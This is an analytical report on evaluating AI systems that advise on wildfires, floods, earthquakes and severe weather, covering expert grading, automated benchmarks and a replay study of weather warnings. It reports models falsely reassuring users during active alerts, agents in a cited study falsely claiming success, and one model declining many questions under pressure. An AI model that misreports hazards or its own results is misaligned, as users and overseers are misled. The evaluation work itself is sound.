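precision = correctly reported statistics / all statistics reported

Across the ten sessions, 80 of 81 statistics and all 45 citations matched. The exception was the claim about "potentially high" spring risk in Mora County. The Denver session scored 10/10 because the program copied the RCP 4.5 figures accurately. These scores don't measure whether the program retrieved the right data or what it left out.

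The comparison test did catch the switch, because one of its criteria was whether the data matched the request. A junior analyst could check that by comparing the prompt with the dataset's description. The experts had far more knowledge, but nobody had asked them this question. An agency that relies on expert review should probably give its reviewers a short list of specific things to verify, starting with the location, the period and the scenario, before asking for their general opinion.

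### GPT-4 as a second grader

Because experts' time is expensive, Xie and colleagues also tried a model-as-judge, in which one language model grades another's answers. They gave GPT-4 the user's profile, the earlier questions, the retrieved material and the program's answer, and had it fill in nearly the same questionnaire as the experts. GPT-4 graded only answers the program gave immediately after retrieving data or literature.

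GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 97 of 154 relevance ratings (63.0%), 15 of 20 entailment ratings (75%) and 56 of 84 accessibility ratings (66.7%). Most of the disagreements were mild. In 51 of the 57 disagreements about relevance, one grader chose "Yes" and the other "Could be better", and GPT-4 was typically stricter.

These percentages are a poor measure of how well GPT-4 judges, because the experts said "Yes" to almost everything. They took off only 6 points over all 405 relevance ratings, so at most 12 ratings were not "Yes". Even if all 12 were among the 154 that GPT-4 also graded, a useless program that always printed "Yes" would have agreed with the experts on 142 of them, or 92%, which is nearly 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4's agreement.

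The disagreements between GPT-4 and the experts are more informative. In one, the fire-weather data changed very little over time, and WildfireGPT described the risk as "relatively stable". GPT-4 flagged that this could mislead, since the risk might still increase. In another, a user asked about protecting cherry trees, but the retrieved research covered only the wider family of trees. GPT-4 labelled the advice unsupported, while the expert thought it reasonable given the literature available. Both cases fit Xie and colleagues' suspicion that experts were filling gaps from their own knowledge.

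The session on oak woodland near Naperville may be another example. WildfireGPT found three recorded fires between 2018 and 2021, two of them in March, and inferred that March might be when land managers carry out controlled burns. It then retrieved a study that supported March fires for regenerating white oak in northeastern Illinois. Finally, it advised continuing to burn in March, when fire-weather values were historically lower. The expert praised this as nuanced, and the session scored 3/3 on entailment.

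The advice may well be sound, and the oak study supports it. But three fires are very weak evidence of a local custom, and the program's fire-weather figures are seasonal averages, which don't show how March differs from May. A specialist who already knows when to burn an oak woodland can see that the conclusion is sensible and may not mind how the program reached it. Someone without that knowledge, reading similar reasoning about a less familiar forest, would have to rely on the reasoning alone.

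For this reason, GPT-4, the stricter grader, may sometimes be more useful to a non-expert. Many of its objections on relevance arose because the retrieved data didn't exactly match the period or place the user had asked about. The experts let this pass because they knew how limited the available data were. The Denver switch was a similar mismatch, so a judge like GPT-4 might have flagged it, although the paper doesn't give GPT-4's verdict on those answers. Some of GPT-4's other objections seem fussy, such as calls for simpler wording in answers that suited a specialist. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 couldn't yet replace the experts. A partly overlapping team later developed the SCORE grading method and warned that high scores can create false confidence.

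### Who did the rating, and under what conditions

All the raters worked for the laboratory that built WildfireGPT. The paper's acknowledgements credit three of its co-authors with significant contributions to the case studies, so some people may have been grading their own system. Even honest colleagues know what a prototype is meant to do, and tend to judge it by that rather than by what a county would need.

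The experts also graded only WildfireGPT, and they knew what they were grading. They did not score unlabelled answers from plain GPT-4 or a human consultant on the same form. Without that comparison, it's hard to know whether 98% for relevance to the user's profession is impressive, since a fluent general-purpose chatbot might have scored 95%.

The 69 answers came from only ten sessions, one per case, so the sample is much smaller than it appears. The number of sessions matters more than the number of answers because if the program uses the wrong scenario or location, the mistake can affect every answer that follows. A fault that spoiled one session in five would have about an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10) of not appearing in ten sessions. The chance is about 60% for a fault that spoiled one session in twenty, which would be intolerable in a tool that every county in a state relied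 on.

The facilitator's help probably raised the scores too. Besides stalling between stages, GPT-4-turbo sometimes misspelled a function's name, which stopped the program from fetching data. The facilitator knew how to get it working again, but the questionnaire had no place to record this help. Newer models make such mistakes far less often, so the problem may matter less for a system built today, but a planner working alone would have had a worse experience than the scores imply.

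The ten sessions all concerned planning or recovery, and none involved a fire that was still burning. Argonne National Laboratory's public page on the program, *WildfireGPT*, nevertheless lists firefighters among those who could benefit and mentions decisions about allocating resources. An expert with an hour to talk through an answer can examine it more carefully than a commander managing a fire in the middle of the night.

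Finally, nobody measured the program's effect on decisions. The closest thing to evidence of practical value comes from the 2024 trial, whose expert estimated that finding and interpreting such data typically takes hours and used some of the retrieved papers in his own work. In the later sessions, the expert on Las Vegas, New Mexico, confirmed that the program had identified a real problem, because sediment was overwhelming the town's water treatment plant, but the expert already knew about the plant. Agreement with what a specialist knows is a good sign that advice is sensible, but it does not show whether the advice would improve anyone's plan.

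The program sometimes offered experts a point they thought others would overlook, such as the income a Virginia landowner might get from carbon credits, or the cultural value of a site at risk. Xie and colleagues leave the effect on the speed and quality of decisions to future research. To test whether such points change decisions, researchers could ask planners to write down a choice before and after using the program, and have outside specialists grade both without knowing which was which.

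## Benchmarks and automated scores, and what a high score leaves out

Suppose 5 days of a county's 100-day fire season are dangerous. A program that answers "calm" every day is 95% accurate but misses every dangerous day. A second program warns on 4 of the dangerous days and raises false alarms on 10 of the 95 calm ones. Its accuracy is only 89%, yet most emergency managers would much rather have it. If missing a dangerous day is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the first program's mistakes do as much harm as 50 false alarms, and the second's do as much as 20.

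Accuracy is misleading here because it gives every day the same weight, and most days are calm. Researchers have built more elaborate automated tests for disaster advice, which cover far more questions than the experts who rated WildfireGPT could. But these tests also average the scores for many answers, and some serious faults barely change the average.

### How SCORE grades an answer

Shomee and colleagues published SCORE in February 2026. The name stands for specificity, context utilization, robustness and relevance, the four things it mainly measures. It doesn't need a correct answer for comparison, which is useful because experts have written few for questions about natural hazards. The answers in its 1,412 question-answer pairs are therefore machine-written, and the dataset doesn't show which are right.

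Software fills in question templates from an invented user profile, which combines one of 40 professions, such as dam safety inspector or substation engineer, with a place, a time frame and a type of concern. The questions cover seven hazards, each paired with US counties prone to it: cold waves, heat waves, coastal flooding, ice storms, hurricanes, drought and wildfire. They do not cover river floods, tornadoes or earthquakes.

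Random combinations sometimes produce strange questions, such as one in which a wastewater specialist asks how an ice storm would affect "coastal protection" in Richland, South Carolina, a county well inland. For each question, a search program fetched the five most similar abstracts from about 600,000 climate-related records, and GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 used them to write an answer. The abstracts for Richland included one about Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, and one about hurricane damage in North Carolina.

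To measure specificity, a language model splits the answer into single factual claims and picks out any hazard, location, timeline or intensity they mention. Three model judges then label each detail "yes" if the retrieved abstracts support it, "no" if they don't, and "n/a" if the claim doesn't mention it. The majority label counts. For each kind of detail, the method averages the yeses (1) and noes (0), giving h, l, t and i, and combines them:

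specificity = (0.6h + 0.2l + 0.1t + 0.1i) / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)

If the answer never mentions one kind of detail, that term drops out of the top and its weight drops out of the bottom.

An answer might have support for all of its hazards (h = 1), half of its locations (l = 0.5) and none of its time frames (t = 0), and not mention intensity. Its score would be (0.6 + 0.1 + 0) / 0.9, or about 0.78. An engineer who used this answer to choose a drainage standard for the next thirty years would be relying on a time frame with no evidence behind it, even though the score looks respectable.

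Deleting the unsupported time frames would raise the score to 0.7 / 0.8, about 0.88. Deleting the locations as well would raise it to 0.6 / 0.6, a perfect 1. So an answer can improve its specificity score by becoming vaguer. Shomee and colleagues sensibly left absent details out of the formula, since many good answers don't need to mention intensity, but this also excludes missing details that the user badly wanted.

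The location check is also loose, because it requires only a state-level match. Evidence about fires in Siskiyou County would count as support for a claim about San Diego County, at the opposite end of California. The judges compare claims only with the retrieved abstracts, and Shomee and colleagues state that this step doesn't assess whether a claim is factually correct. If an old abstract describes a levee as sound, a claim that the levee is sound gets a "yes" even if the levee has since failed.

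The robustness test rewords the question and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one, then changes the hazard or the place and checks that the answer changes too. After rewording, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.89 for similarity with both judges, and Gemini's scored 0.87 and 0.86. When the hazard or place changed, Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, probably because they were more generic. A reader who sees one answer at a time might never notice that. A high similarity score after rewording doesn't show that the answers are correct, since the program that always answers "calm" would get full marks.

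To measure relevance, SCORE has the judge model read the answer and write five questions that it might be answering. The software then averages their cosine similarity to the original question, the same measure WildfireGPT uses to search for papers. Before the comparison, the judge replaces terms such as "electrical grid" and "wildfire" with placeholders, so that an answer doesn't score well merely by repeating the question's vocabulary.

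This measures whether an answer is on topic. "Residents east of the river should leave tonight" and "Residents east of the river need not leave tonight" would lead to nearly the same five questions, and so would get nearly the same score.

Context utilization is meant to show whether the model used the abstracts or merely agreed with them. The software uses a language model to calculate the probability of each token in the finished answer, then takes the geometric mean. It removes one claim from the retrieved material and recalculates the mean. For example, if the mean falls from 0.250 to 0.246, that claim contributed 0.004, or 1.6%. In the actual results, removing a claim lowered the mean by between 1.3% and 1.7% on average, and by nearly 10% at most. In one case, removing a claim raised the mean by 8.6%, which suggests that the claim was a distraction.

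GPT-4o and Gemini don't provide the probabilities this requires, so Shomee and colleagues used smaller open models as stand-ins. Llama and Qwen models gave similar results, while Gemma and Ministral gave largely unrelated ones. The score therefore depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the model that wrote the answer. It also rises when an answer uses evidence, whether or not the evidence is appropriate, so an answer about South Carolina could score higher by relying on the study of Iqaluit.

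### When the judges disagree

The choice of judge can change the result a good deal. With GPT-4o as judge, Gemini's answers and GPT-4o's own were practically tied for relevance, at 0.68 and 0.69. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as judge, Gemini was clearly ahead, at 0.83 to 0.73. But both judges ranked GPT-4o first for specificity.

An agency that saw only "relevance 0.83" in a vendor's brochure could not know that a different judge would have given 0.68. The score means very little unless the vendor also names the judge and shows how the same judge scored a competing system.

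Shomee and colleagues also compared the judges with ten human annotators, who rated 50 answers, with two annotators per answer. The table shows how often the two annotators gave the same label, and how often each model gave the same label as an annotator.

| Who is compared | Hazard | Location | Timeline | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 92% | 86% | 52% | 78% |
| Annotator and GPT-4o | 88% | 77% | 45% | 75% |
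| Annotator and Qwen3-8B | 88% | 73% | 40% | 59% |

The Richland answer shows how people and models can reach different labels. It described risks over "the next 30 to 50 years", a range taken from the user's profile, not the abstracts. The annotators marked the timeline as supported because the answer gave one. GPT-4o marked it "n/a" because the wording was vague, and Qwen3-8B marked it unsupported. Qwen's label seems to follow the written rule most closely, but it counts as a mismatch because it differs from the human label.

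For relevance, the rank correlation between two annotators was only 0.22, where 1 would mean that they ranked the answers identically. The correlation between annotators and the models was slightly higher, at 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Qwen. Shomee and colleagues conclude that the automated measures are reasonable proxies for human judgement. That seems generous, because if two people barely agree about which answers are relevant, agreeing with a person as well as another person does is a very easy standard to meet. On all four details in the table, the models didn't meet even that standard. The low agreement between annotators also means that a panel of human raters wouldn't necessarily give a steadier score.

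In a warning about their own results, Shomee and colleagues write that high scores on relevance, robustness or specificity "may create false confidence" if people treat them as definitive indicators that a system is safe or ready to deploy. The specificity formula could have this effect even if every figure is reported correctly. A manager who reads "specificity: 0.78" will probably assume that most of the details are right, and may not think to ask about the dates.

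### Quizzes, passages and plans

*DisasterQA* (Rawat, 2024) tests models on 707 multiple-choice questions collected from quiz and document-sharing sites such as Quizlet and Scribd. Some are practice questions for the exam that certifies American emergency managers, while others are as simple as what causes a tsunami. GPT-4o scored highest of the five models tested, at 85.78%. These models are now old, so the score is mainly of historical interest.

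In Rawat's results, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, was more confident than GPT-4 Turbo but less accurate. Llama gave its chosen answers an average probability of about 97% and was right 73% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo gave its answers an average probability of 39% and was right 82% of the time.

Rawat also tried telling the models that people might die if they answered incorrectly. This did not significantly change any model's accuracy, but Gemini 1.5 Flash then failed to answer 73 of the questions. Gemini still scored 82% because Rawat left unanswered questions out of the calculation. Counting them as wrong would give about 74%. An emergency manager with an urgent question would probably prefer to count them as wrong, although declining to answer may be safer than guessing.

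*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, built at Texas A&M University, with 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 open-ended questions. Models drafted much of the material from passages in disaster documents, and researchers with backgrounds in disaster resilience checked and rewrote it. Twenty models answered each question under three conditions: from memory, with only the passage containing the answer, and with that passage shuffled among four misleading ones. The third condition is closest to how retrieval works in practice.

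On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 93.1% from memory, 99.7% with the right passage, and 96.7% with the misleading passages added. Chen and colleagues describe performance as degrading sharply under noise. GPT-5.2, the best model, lost only three percentage points, but its wrong answers rose from 7 to 66 out of 2,000. Whether that matters depends on which questions it got wrong, and accuracy alone doesn't show this.

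Small differences between high scores are hard to interpret. Human experts who independently answered 1,000 of the questions matched the answer key 95.4% of the time, so some of the differences between strong models may reflect how the key's writers interpreted the questions.

For the open-ended questions, the researchers broke 200 model answers into "keypoints", the separate facts that a complete answer should contain, such as "coordinate with local fire services". Annotators then checked which of these appeared in each system's answer:

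coverage = keypoints present / all keypoints

Given the right document along with four misleading ones, GPT-5.2 covered 93.5% of keypoints and Gemini 3 Pro covered 91.5%. Gemma-7B, a much smaller model, covered 69.7%, less than the 72.9% it covered without any documents.

Keypoint coverage is a clear improvement on older measures that count shared words, such as ROUGE-L. Gemma-7B had the highest ROUGE-L score of all twenty models when it had the right passage, at 0.467 against 0.286 for GPT-5.2, but its keypoint coverage was lower than GPT-5.2's, at 89.7% against 94.6%. A text-matching measure also failed in a replay of real weather warnings.

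But coverage gives every keypoint the same weight, so an answer with four out of five scores 80% whether it omits the name of an agency or the instruction to boil water. It also doesn't penalize false statements, so an answer could include all five keypoints, recommend a closed evacuation route, and still score 100%.

The test's balance creates another problem. It has equal numbers of questions on eight types of disaster, including hazards from space. This tests breadth fairly, but the average score would mislead a county that floods every other year, because floods and storms together make up only a quarter of the questions. Chen and colleagues recommend treating the results as "diagnostic signals" and not as guarantees that a system is ready to deploy.

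Newer systems do more than answer questions. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models can plan a sequence of steps using 26 software tools for jobs such as forecasting rain, estimating flood depth and assessing damaged buildings. Its 233 tasks each need one to nine steps. Several tools sound alike but have different uses, such as one that finds objects in fog and another that finds them in low light. A plan counts as correct only if it has the right tools in the right order, with every output connected to the right input.

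The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 73.39% of plans right, and GPT-5.4 got at most 65.67%. Gemini was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but got only 53–61% of four-step tasks right, depending on the planning method. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. A 57% success rate over four steps implies that s is about 0.87, and a plan of nine such steps would succeed less than 30% of the time. This is only a rough guide because real steps aren't independent, but it shows why a system that handles short requests well can fail on long ones.

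Chen and colleagues also recorded the first mistake in each failed plan. With four of the five planning methods, the most common was choosing the wrong tool, which accounted for 50–58% of failures. Other failed plans used the right tools but connected them wrongly. With one method, Llama-3.3-70B picked the right tools on 61% of tasks but produced a fully correct plan on only 39%. Wrong connections could be hard for a reviewer to spot because the tools themselves look sensible.

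However, exact matching may understate how well the models would perform in use. Nobody ran the tools, so a model could not see an error message and correct itself, as many current agents can. Exact matching also fails a plan for a needless but harmless extra step, just as it does for feeding the wrong rainfall data into a flood model.

### A high correlation with a large error

*LLMs as World Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models against reports that residents sent to the US Geological Survey after two California earthquakes, Napa in 2014 and Ridgecrest in 2019, rather than against the prewritten answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave the models each earthquake's magnitude and location, along with the soil, buildings, population and a street photograph at about 5,000 points per earthquake. The models estimated shaking at each point on the Modified Mercalli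 scale, which runs from I (hardly felt) to XII (total damage). The researchers then averaged these estimates by zip code and county and compared them with the residents' reports.

The paper's abstract reports a correlation of 0.88 and an error of 0.77 levels as zip-code results, but the paper's table lists both as county results, from different models and different earthquakes. GPT-4o had the correlation of 0.88 for Napa, where its typical error was 2.37 levels. GPT-4.1-mini had the error of 0.77 levels for Ridgecrest, where its correlation was 0.76. For zip codes, the best correlation was 0.77 and the smallest error was 0.92 levels.

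A model's estimates can correlate highly with reported shaking and still be far off, because correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together. Suppose three towns experience shaking of intensity IV, V and VI, and a model predicts VI, VII and VIII. The correlation is 1, but every estimate is two levels too high. At level VI a little plaster falls, while at VIII ordinary buildings partly collapse. The estimates would still help a state decide which town to inspect first, but a state that used them to plan shelter beds would prepare far too many.

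The models may also have partly remembered these earthquakes from their training text. The prompt gave a false date in June 2025, and in a further check Li and colleagues removed the names of the city and state. GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as before. The zip-code correlation for Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.58 to 0.38, which the researchers don't regard as significant. Their conclusion that they can rule out leakage seems too strong, since the magnitude and other clues were apparently still in the prompt and the Napa earthquake is well documented. They recommend using such predictions to support expert judgement, not to replace it.

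### What the tests don't measure

The five tests have different gaps, although none of them uses live data or follows the answer through to a decision.

| Test | Source of facts | Check on location | Treatment of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | Stored research abstracts | Same state is enough | Fixed weights for kinds of detail |
| DisasterQA | The model's memory | None | Every question counts equally |
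| DisastQA | Memory or stored passages | Only where the question involves a place | Every question or keypoint counts equally |
| DisasterBench | Tool descriptions | No separate check | Any error fails the whole plan |
| Earthquake simulation | Records of two past earthquakes | Zip code and county | Larger numerical errors count more |

The lack of live data matters most for emergency response. A model could score 97% on stored passages and still give dangerous advice because its connection to the weather service had failed an hour earlier. For planners, the loose treatment of location is probably a bigger problem.

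A high benchmark score doesn't show what a user would decide after reading the answer. An answer may be complete and correct but so hard to read that the user acts on the wrong part of it. Shomee and colleagues applied a standard readability formula to the models' answers, and it rated 1,375 of GPT-4o's 1,412 in the most difficult category, suited to college graduates or above. A hydraulic engineer at a desk could cope with that, but a shift supervisor at two in the morning might not. Researchers would have to watch people use the answers to find out how reading difficulty affects their decisions.

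### Weighting errors by severity

Severity is easier to build into a score. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of York, suggest combining several measures, setting an error's severity by its context, and sending critical cases to a person when the automated judges disagree. In their worked example from surgery, one model plays an anaesthetist and summarises a patient's risks, others play specialists and write their own summaries, and a judge compares them.

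Their example is a patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable for years to high levels of oxygen. An anaesthetist who doesn't know this could kill the patient with routine care. A summary that covers nine risks perfectly but omits this one is therefore a failure, even though it is 90% complete.

Their score gives 30% of the weight to coverage of the specialist's risks and 30% to a short list of critical items. Correctness gets 20%, and the order of priorities and the recommended actions get 10% each. If the summary misses a critical item, its mark for critical items can't exceed 0.40. Suppose it is perfect in every other respect. The total out of 100 is

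100 × (0.30 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 82

which would count as medium agreement. Even a heavy weight, then, doesn't stop good marks elsewhere from hiding a fatal omission. Clegg and colleagues therefore add a hard limit. Any major miss caps the total at 69, which puts it in the "low" band, and flags the case for human review.

A version for floods could have a rule that advice about any area under an evacuation order must mention the order. An emergency manager could write a dozen such rules in an afternoon. Writing them would also be a good way for the county to decide which mistakes it considers worst.

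The scheme has a serious gap, which Clegg and colleagues acknowledge. If the anaesthetist model and the specialist model both miss the bleomycin, their assessments match and nothing triggers a review. Disagreement is a useful warning only when the judge models make different mistakes. Clegg and colleagues also found that their judge model used terms such as "penalise" without defining how much to deduct, so they want ordinary software to do the arithmetic wherever possible. They report no error rates, so they have not yet shown that the design works.

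In SCORE, two judges currently outvote the third, and the score does not show the disagreement. The York approach would instead send a split on a critical detail to a person. The threshold for review would need some care. SCORE's human annotators disagreed about the timeline in 24 of 50 answers, and if the automated judges split as often, people would have to review nearly half of the answers.

### What automated scores are good for

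Automated scores are still worth using. Ten expert sessions can easily miss an occasional fault. A fault that affected one answer in twenty would show up about 70 times across SCORE's 1,412 questions, if the score measured it. Experts couldn't grade that many answers every time a developer changed the system.

Developers need to test every change, because small ones can have large, unexpected effects. In *DisasterBench*, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step, which usually helps, cut its share of correct plans from 58% to 36% because the longer reasoning interfered with the strict format required for the plans. A developer who made that change in a working system and tried two or three short requests might have missed the drop, but rerunning 233 stored tasks would have revealed it the same day.

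Stored tests also let outsiders check a result by rerunning it, which they can't do with an expert's impression from last year. Shomee and colleagues have published SCORE's code, questions, answers and specificity results, so a county's consultant could recompute the scores with another judge or different weights.

The scores themselves can also improve. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues propose reporting two numbers for long answers in fields such as law and medicine. Precision measures how much of the answer is accurate and relevant, and recall measures how much of the required content it includes. The program that always answers "calm" has a recall of 0 out of 5 for dangerous days, however many calm days the test includes.

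An agency could apply the same idea by keeping a file of dangerous cases, including any that its system has got wrong before, and testing the system on all of them before each update. It would report the number of misses separately from the average score and hold back any update that added a miss. Running the tests would be easy, but assembling the file would be harder because someone has to establish what the right advice would have been in each case.

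## Replaying real weather warnings to test a model's advice

The US National Weather Service publishes each severe-weather alert with its area and times, which gives testers part of the right answer to compare with a system's advice. A tester can save an alert, replay the same situation for the system later, and check whether its advice reflects the danger. Fadurudeen (2026) did this in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* with Stormwise, a program he had built to give storm-preparation advice through a voice assistant.

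The idea came from a test of Stormwise in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. Fadurudeen compared the full system with a stripped-down version that received only the season and the current weather. The stripped-down version reported no active alerts, when the Weather Service had issued two. That answer gave a user reason not to check elsewhere, as they might have done after vague advice. One incident doesn't show how common the problem is, so he set out to measure it.

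### Saving the alerts and replaying them

The Weather Service's public feed carries only active alerts and recent history, so someone has to save the alerts as they appear. Fadurudeen's logger checked 61 US cities and six foreign ones every ten minutes between October 19 and 23, 2026. He used its records to build 117 frozen cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 from US cities with none, and 16 from places the Weather Service doesn't cover. Each case stores the alerts and the current conditions together.

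He ran every case through five versions of the system, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The production version receives the alerts' headline details, such as the event, severity and area, but not their full text. Its detailed prompt includes a sentence instructing the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Another version gets the same alerts with a sparse, neutral prompt. Two more get no alerts, and one of these is also instructed to say that it can't see them and to point the user to official sources. The last is the bare model, asked only how to prepare in that city.

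Because the alerts stay fixed, differences between versions come mainly from the prompt or from access to the alerts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for weather assistants because their job is to interpret forecasts, not improve them.

Fadurudeen then read all 342 replies to the alert cases, with the version names hidden. He counted a reply as false reassurance if it denied that an alert existed or indicated there was no hazard or threat. For the days without alerts, he used the severity rating the system attaches to its advice.

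| Version | False reassurance during an alert | Any concern on a day without alerts | Moderate or higher concern on a day without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0/66 | 0/32 | 0/32 |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0/69 | 28/32 | 1/32 |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26/69 | 31/32 | 15/32 |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 31/69 | 32/32 | 15/32 |
| Plain question | 0/69 | no rating | no rating |

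When the model was not given the alerts, it was falsely reassuring in 38% of cases, typically describing calm conditions or saying there was no immediate threat. Unlike the Tucson answer, no reply explicitly denied that an alert existed. This may be because the production system's output format contained the example phrase "no active alerts right now", which Fadurudeen removed from the neutral versions in case it was influencing the model's replies.

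Giving the model the alerts eliminated false reassurance in these cases. Telling it to disclose that it had no alerts did not help. The rate of false reassurance was slightly higher with that instruction, at 45%, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Only 12 of the 69 replies mentioned the missing alerts. The true rate of false reassurance may be higher still, because Fadurudeen counted replies that both disclosed the gap and reassured the user as disclosure.

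This result is discouraging because a disclosure instruction is probably the first fix a developer would try. It also conflicts with an earlier study that Fadurudeen cites, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which a similar instruction cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. The instruction may have done so little in Fadurudeen's study because nothing in the model's input showed that an alert was missing, whereas the software tools in the earlier study visibly failed.

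### Why live alerts were not enough

Giving the model the alerts stopped it from missing real ones, but with a neutral prompt it still raised some concern on 28 of the 32 days (87.5%) when the alert list was empty. With the production prompt, it raised no concern on any of those days.

How bad this is depends on what counts as an alarm. Of the 28 ratings, 27 were only "minor", and some of those may have been reasonable, since a day without an alert can still be windy or icy. If only "moderate" or higher counts, the model raised one false alarm in 32. The versions without alerts did much worse by that standard, with 15 in 32 each. They gave low ratings during many real alerts and high ratings on many quiet days, so their ratings were of little use to the user.

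The 87.5% figure is the share of quiet days with an alarm. Meteorologists more often use the false alarm ratio, which *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for weather forecasts, defines as the share of alarms that were false. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a county has alerts on 5 days in 100, and a system raises an alarm on 87.5% of the other 95 days, or about 83 of them. Even if it also raises an alarm on all five alert days, 83 of its 88 alarms, or 94%, are false.

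It is less certain that users would stop listening. Roulston and Smith assumed a link between false alarms and compliance, but the survey evidence that Fadurudeen cites is mixed. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that the false-alarm ratio in people's counties predicted how they responded to tornado warnings. Lim and colleagues (2019), who surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, concluded that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

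Fadurudeen suspected that the production prompt produced fewer false alarms because of its sentence about days without alerts, and he registered a test of this in advance. Adding the sentence to the neutral prompt cut false alarms from 28 to 10 out of 32, but removing it from the production prompt raised them only from 0 to 1. Something else in the production prompt or output format must have a similar effect, and he hasn't identified what. A developer who tested the sentence only by deleting it would have concluded that it was useless.

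### Three misleading numbers

Before reading the replies by hand, Fadurudeen had software search them for telltale wording. It caught only 4 of the 57 false reassurances, and the other 17 of its 21 flags were wrong. A list of phrases will miss most of the ways to tell someone that the evening looks quiet. These errors made the software's comparison of the versions unreliable. It flagged 15 of the 69 replies from the version without alerts and only 4 from the version told to disclose that it had none, which wrongly suggested that the disclosure instruction removed most of the problem.

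The score of 0/69 for the plain question is also misleading. In all 69 cases the model asked what the user was preparing for and gave no advice about the location. A system that gave no response at all would have received the same score. Asking for clarification may be sensible in a conversation, but it doesn't show how the model would handle the alert.

The third number is the production system's 0/66, which doesn't mean that its true error rate is zero. Fadurudeen used a standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval. When a test finds no errors in n cases, its upper limit simplifies to

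z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

For 66 cases the limit is 3.84 / 69.84, or 5.5%. So the result is compatible with a system that falsely reassures about 55 of every 1,000 people who consult it during an alert. A tester would need about 380 cases without an error to bring the limit below 1%.

The 5.5% limit is slightly too low, because some of the cases involve the same weather. Fadurudeen counts 59 independent events among the 69 alert cases, and zero errors in 59 would give a limit of about 6%. Small samples can also easily mislead. In his 16-case pilot, the version told to disclose its missing alerts gave no false reassurance, but it later failed in 31 of 69 cases.

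The production system also made other mistakes. Of its 66 replies, 58 dealt properly with the alert, three played it down, four addressed the wrong hazard and one gave no real answer. Three more requests failed altogether, so users got a proper response in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%. "Proper" here means only that the reply engaged with the alert, since nobody scored whether the advice was right.

### How much weight the study can bear

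Fadurudeen built the system and labelled every reply himself, and no second person checked the labels. Hiding the version names helped only partly, because a reply that cited a specific warning clearly came from a version with access to it. He had also entered Stormwise in a hackathon with prize money. He discloses all of this and has released the cases, labels and replies for others to check.

A bigger concern is that he wrote the labelling scheme after seeing a result. On a first pass, with a yes-or-no label, he had marked 6 of the production system's 66 replies (9.1%) as false reassurance. After rereading them, he decided that none denied the alert or the hazard, so he wrote a scheme with seven categories and applied it to everything, which brought the production system's rate down to zero.

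The new scheme may well be better, and it added four cases that the first pass had missed. But a user who is told that a flood warning is little to worry about may not care how the reply is classified. If playing down an alert also counts as a failure, the production system fails in 3 of 66 cases (4.5%) and the version without alerts fails in 33 of 69 (48%). Even the production system's original rate of 9.1% is far below 48%. Live alerts therefore seem to reduce failures whichever definition is used, although the rate of exactly zero depends on one person's definitions.

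The narrow range of weather is a more serious limit. Only 9 of the 69 alert cases were rated severe, and none were rated extreme. Because the test ran in late October, it included almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or fire-weather alerts. The computer running the logger was also asleep for 77% of the collection period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. Flash flood warnings, like the one in Tucson, are among those it was most likely to miss.

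Finally, the study covers only one model and one system. The experiment cost about $7 in model fees, so an agency could afford to repeat it with its own system every time the developer changed the prompt.

### Faults that a quiz would not find

Replay can also reveal faults in how information reaches the model, a step that most question-and-answer tests leave out. An early version of Fadurudeen's dataset included ten tsunami alerts, all of them test messages that the Weather Service broadcasts to check its equipment. He noticed only because one of the model's replies correctly identified an alert as a test. He removed the ten alerts, but the production software he studied still doesn't check whether an alert is marked "Actual" or "Test", so it could present a test to a user as a real tsunami alert. Some chatbots had already given people wrong information during a real tsunami warning in July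 2025.

The three failed requests came from flood and storm cases in Phoenix and Los Angeles. When Fadurudeen reran them, the replies used 439 to 488 of the 500 tokens the system allowed, so the original replies were probably cut off at that limit. If so, the system tends to fail when the situation is complicated, and a test with only simple questions might never reveal this fault.

Replay also requires a system to do well on both quiet and dangerous days. Most of the benchmarks discussed earlier score one question at a time, and their questions assume a hazard. *SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap, although its 600 questions come from real American weather events of 2021 and include decisions about issuing alerts. A system that always assumed the worst would lose few points, because the questions start from recorded events. The best overall score, from Qwen3.7-Plus,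 was only 0.443 out of 1. Letting that model consult similar cases from earlier years raised its score for response decisions from 0.253 to 0.537. Ni and colleagues also warn that in live use data can arrive late or go missing and forecasts keep changing.

### Replays of floods, tornadoes and fires

Automation did much better in another replay. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read official Chinese rain warnings and decide whether to start a city's drainage pumps early. They replayed ten real storms in a computer simulation of the sewers. The existing rules start the pumps when the water reaches a set level. Compared with those rules, the system cut flooding and sewer overflow by 69.1% to 90.6%, with the smallest reduction in the worst storm.

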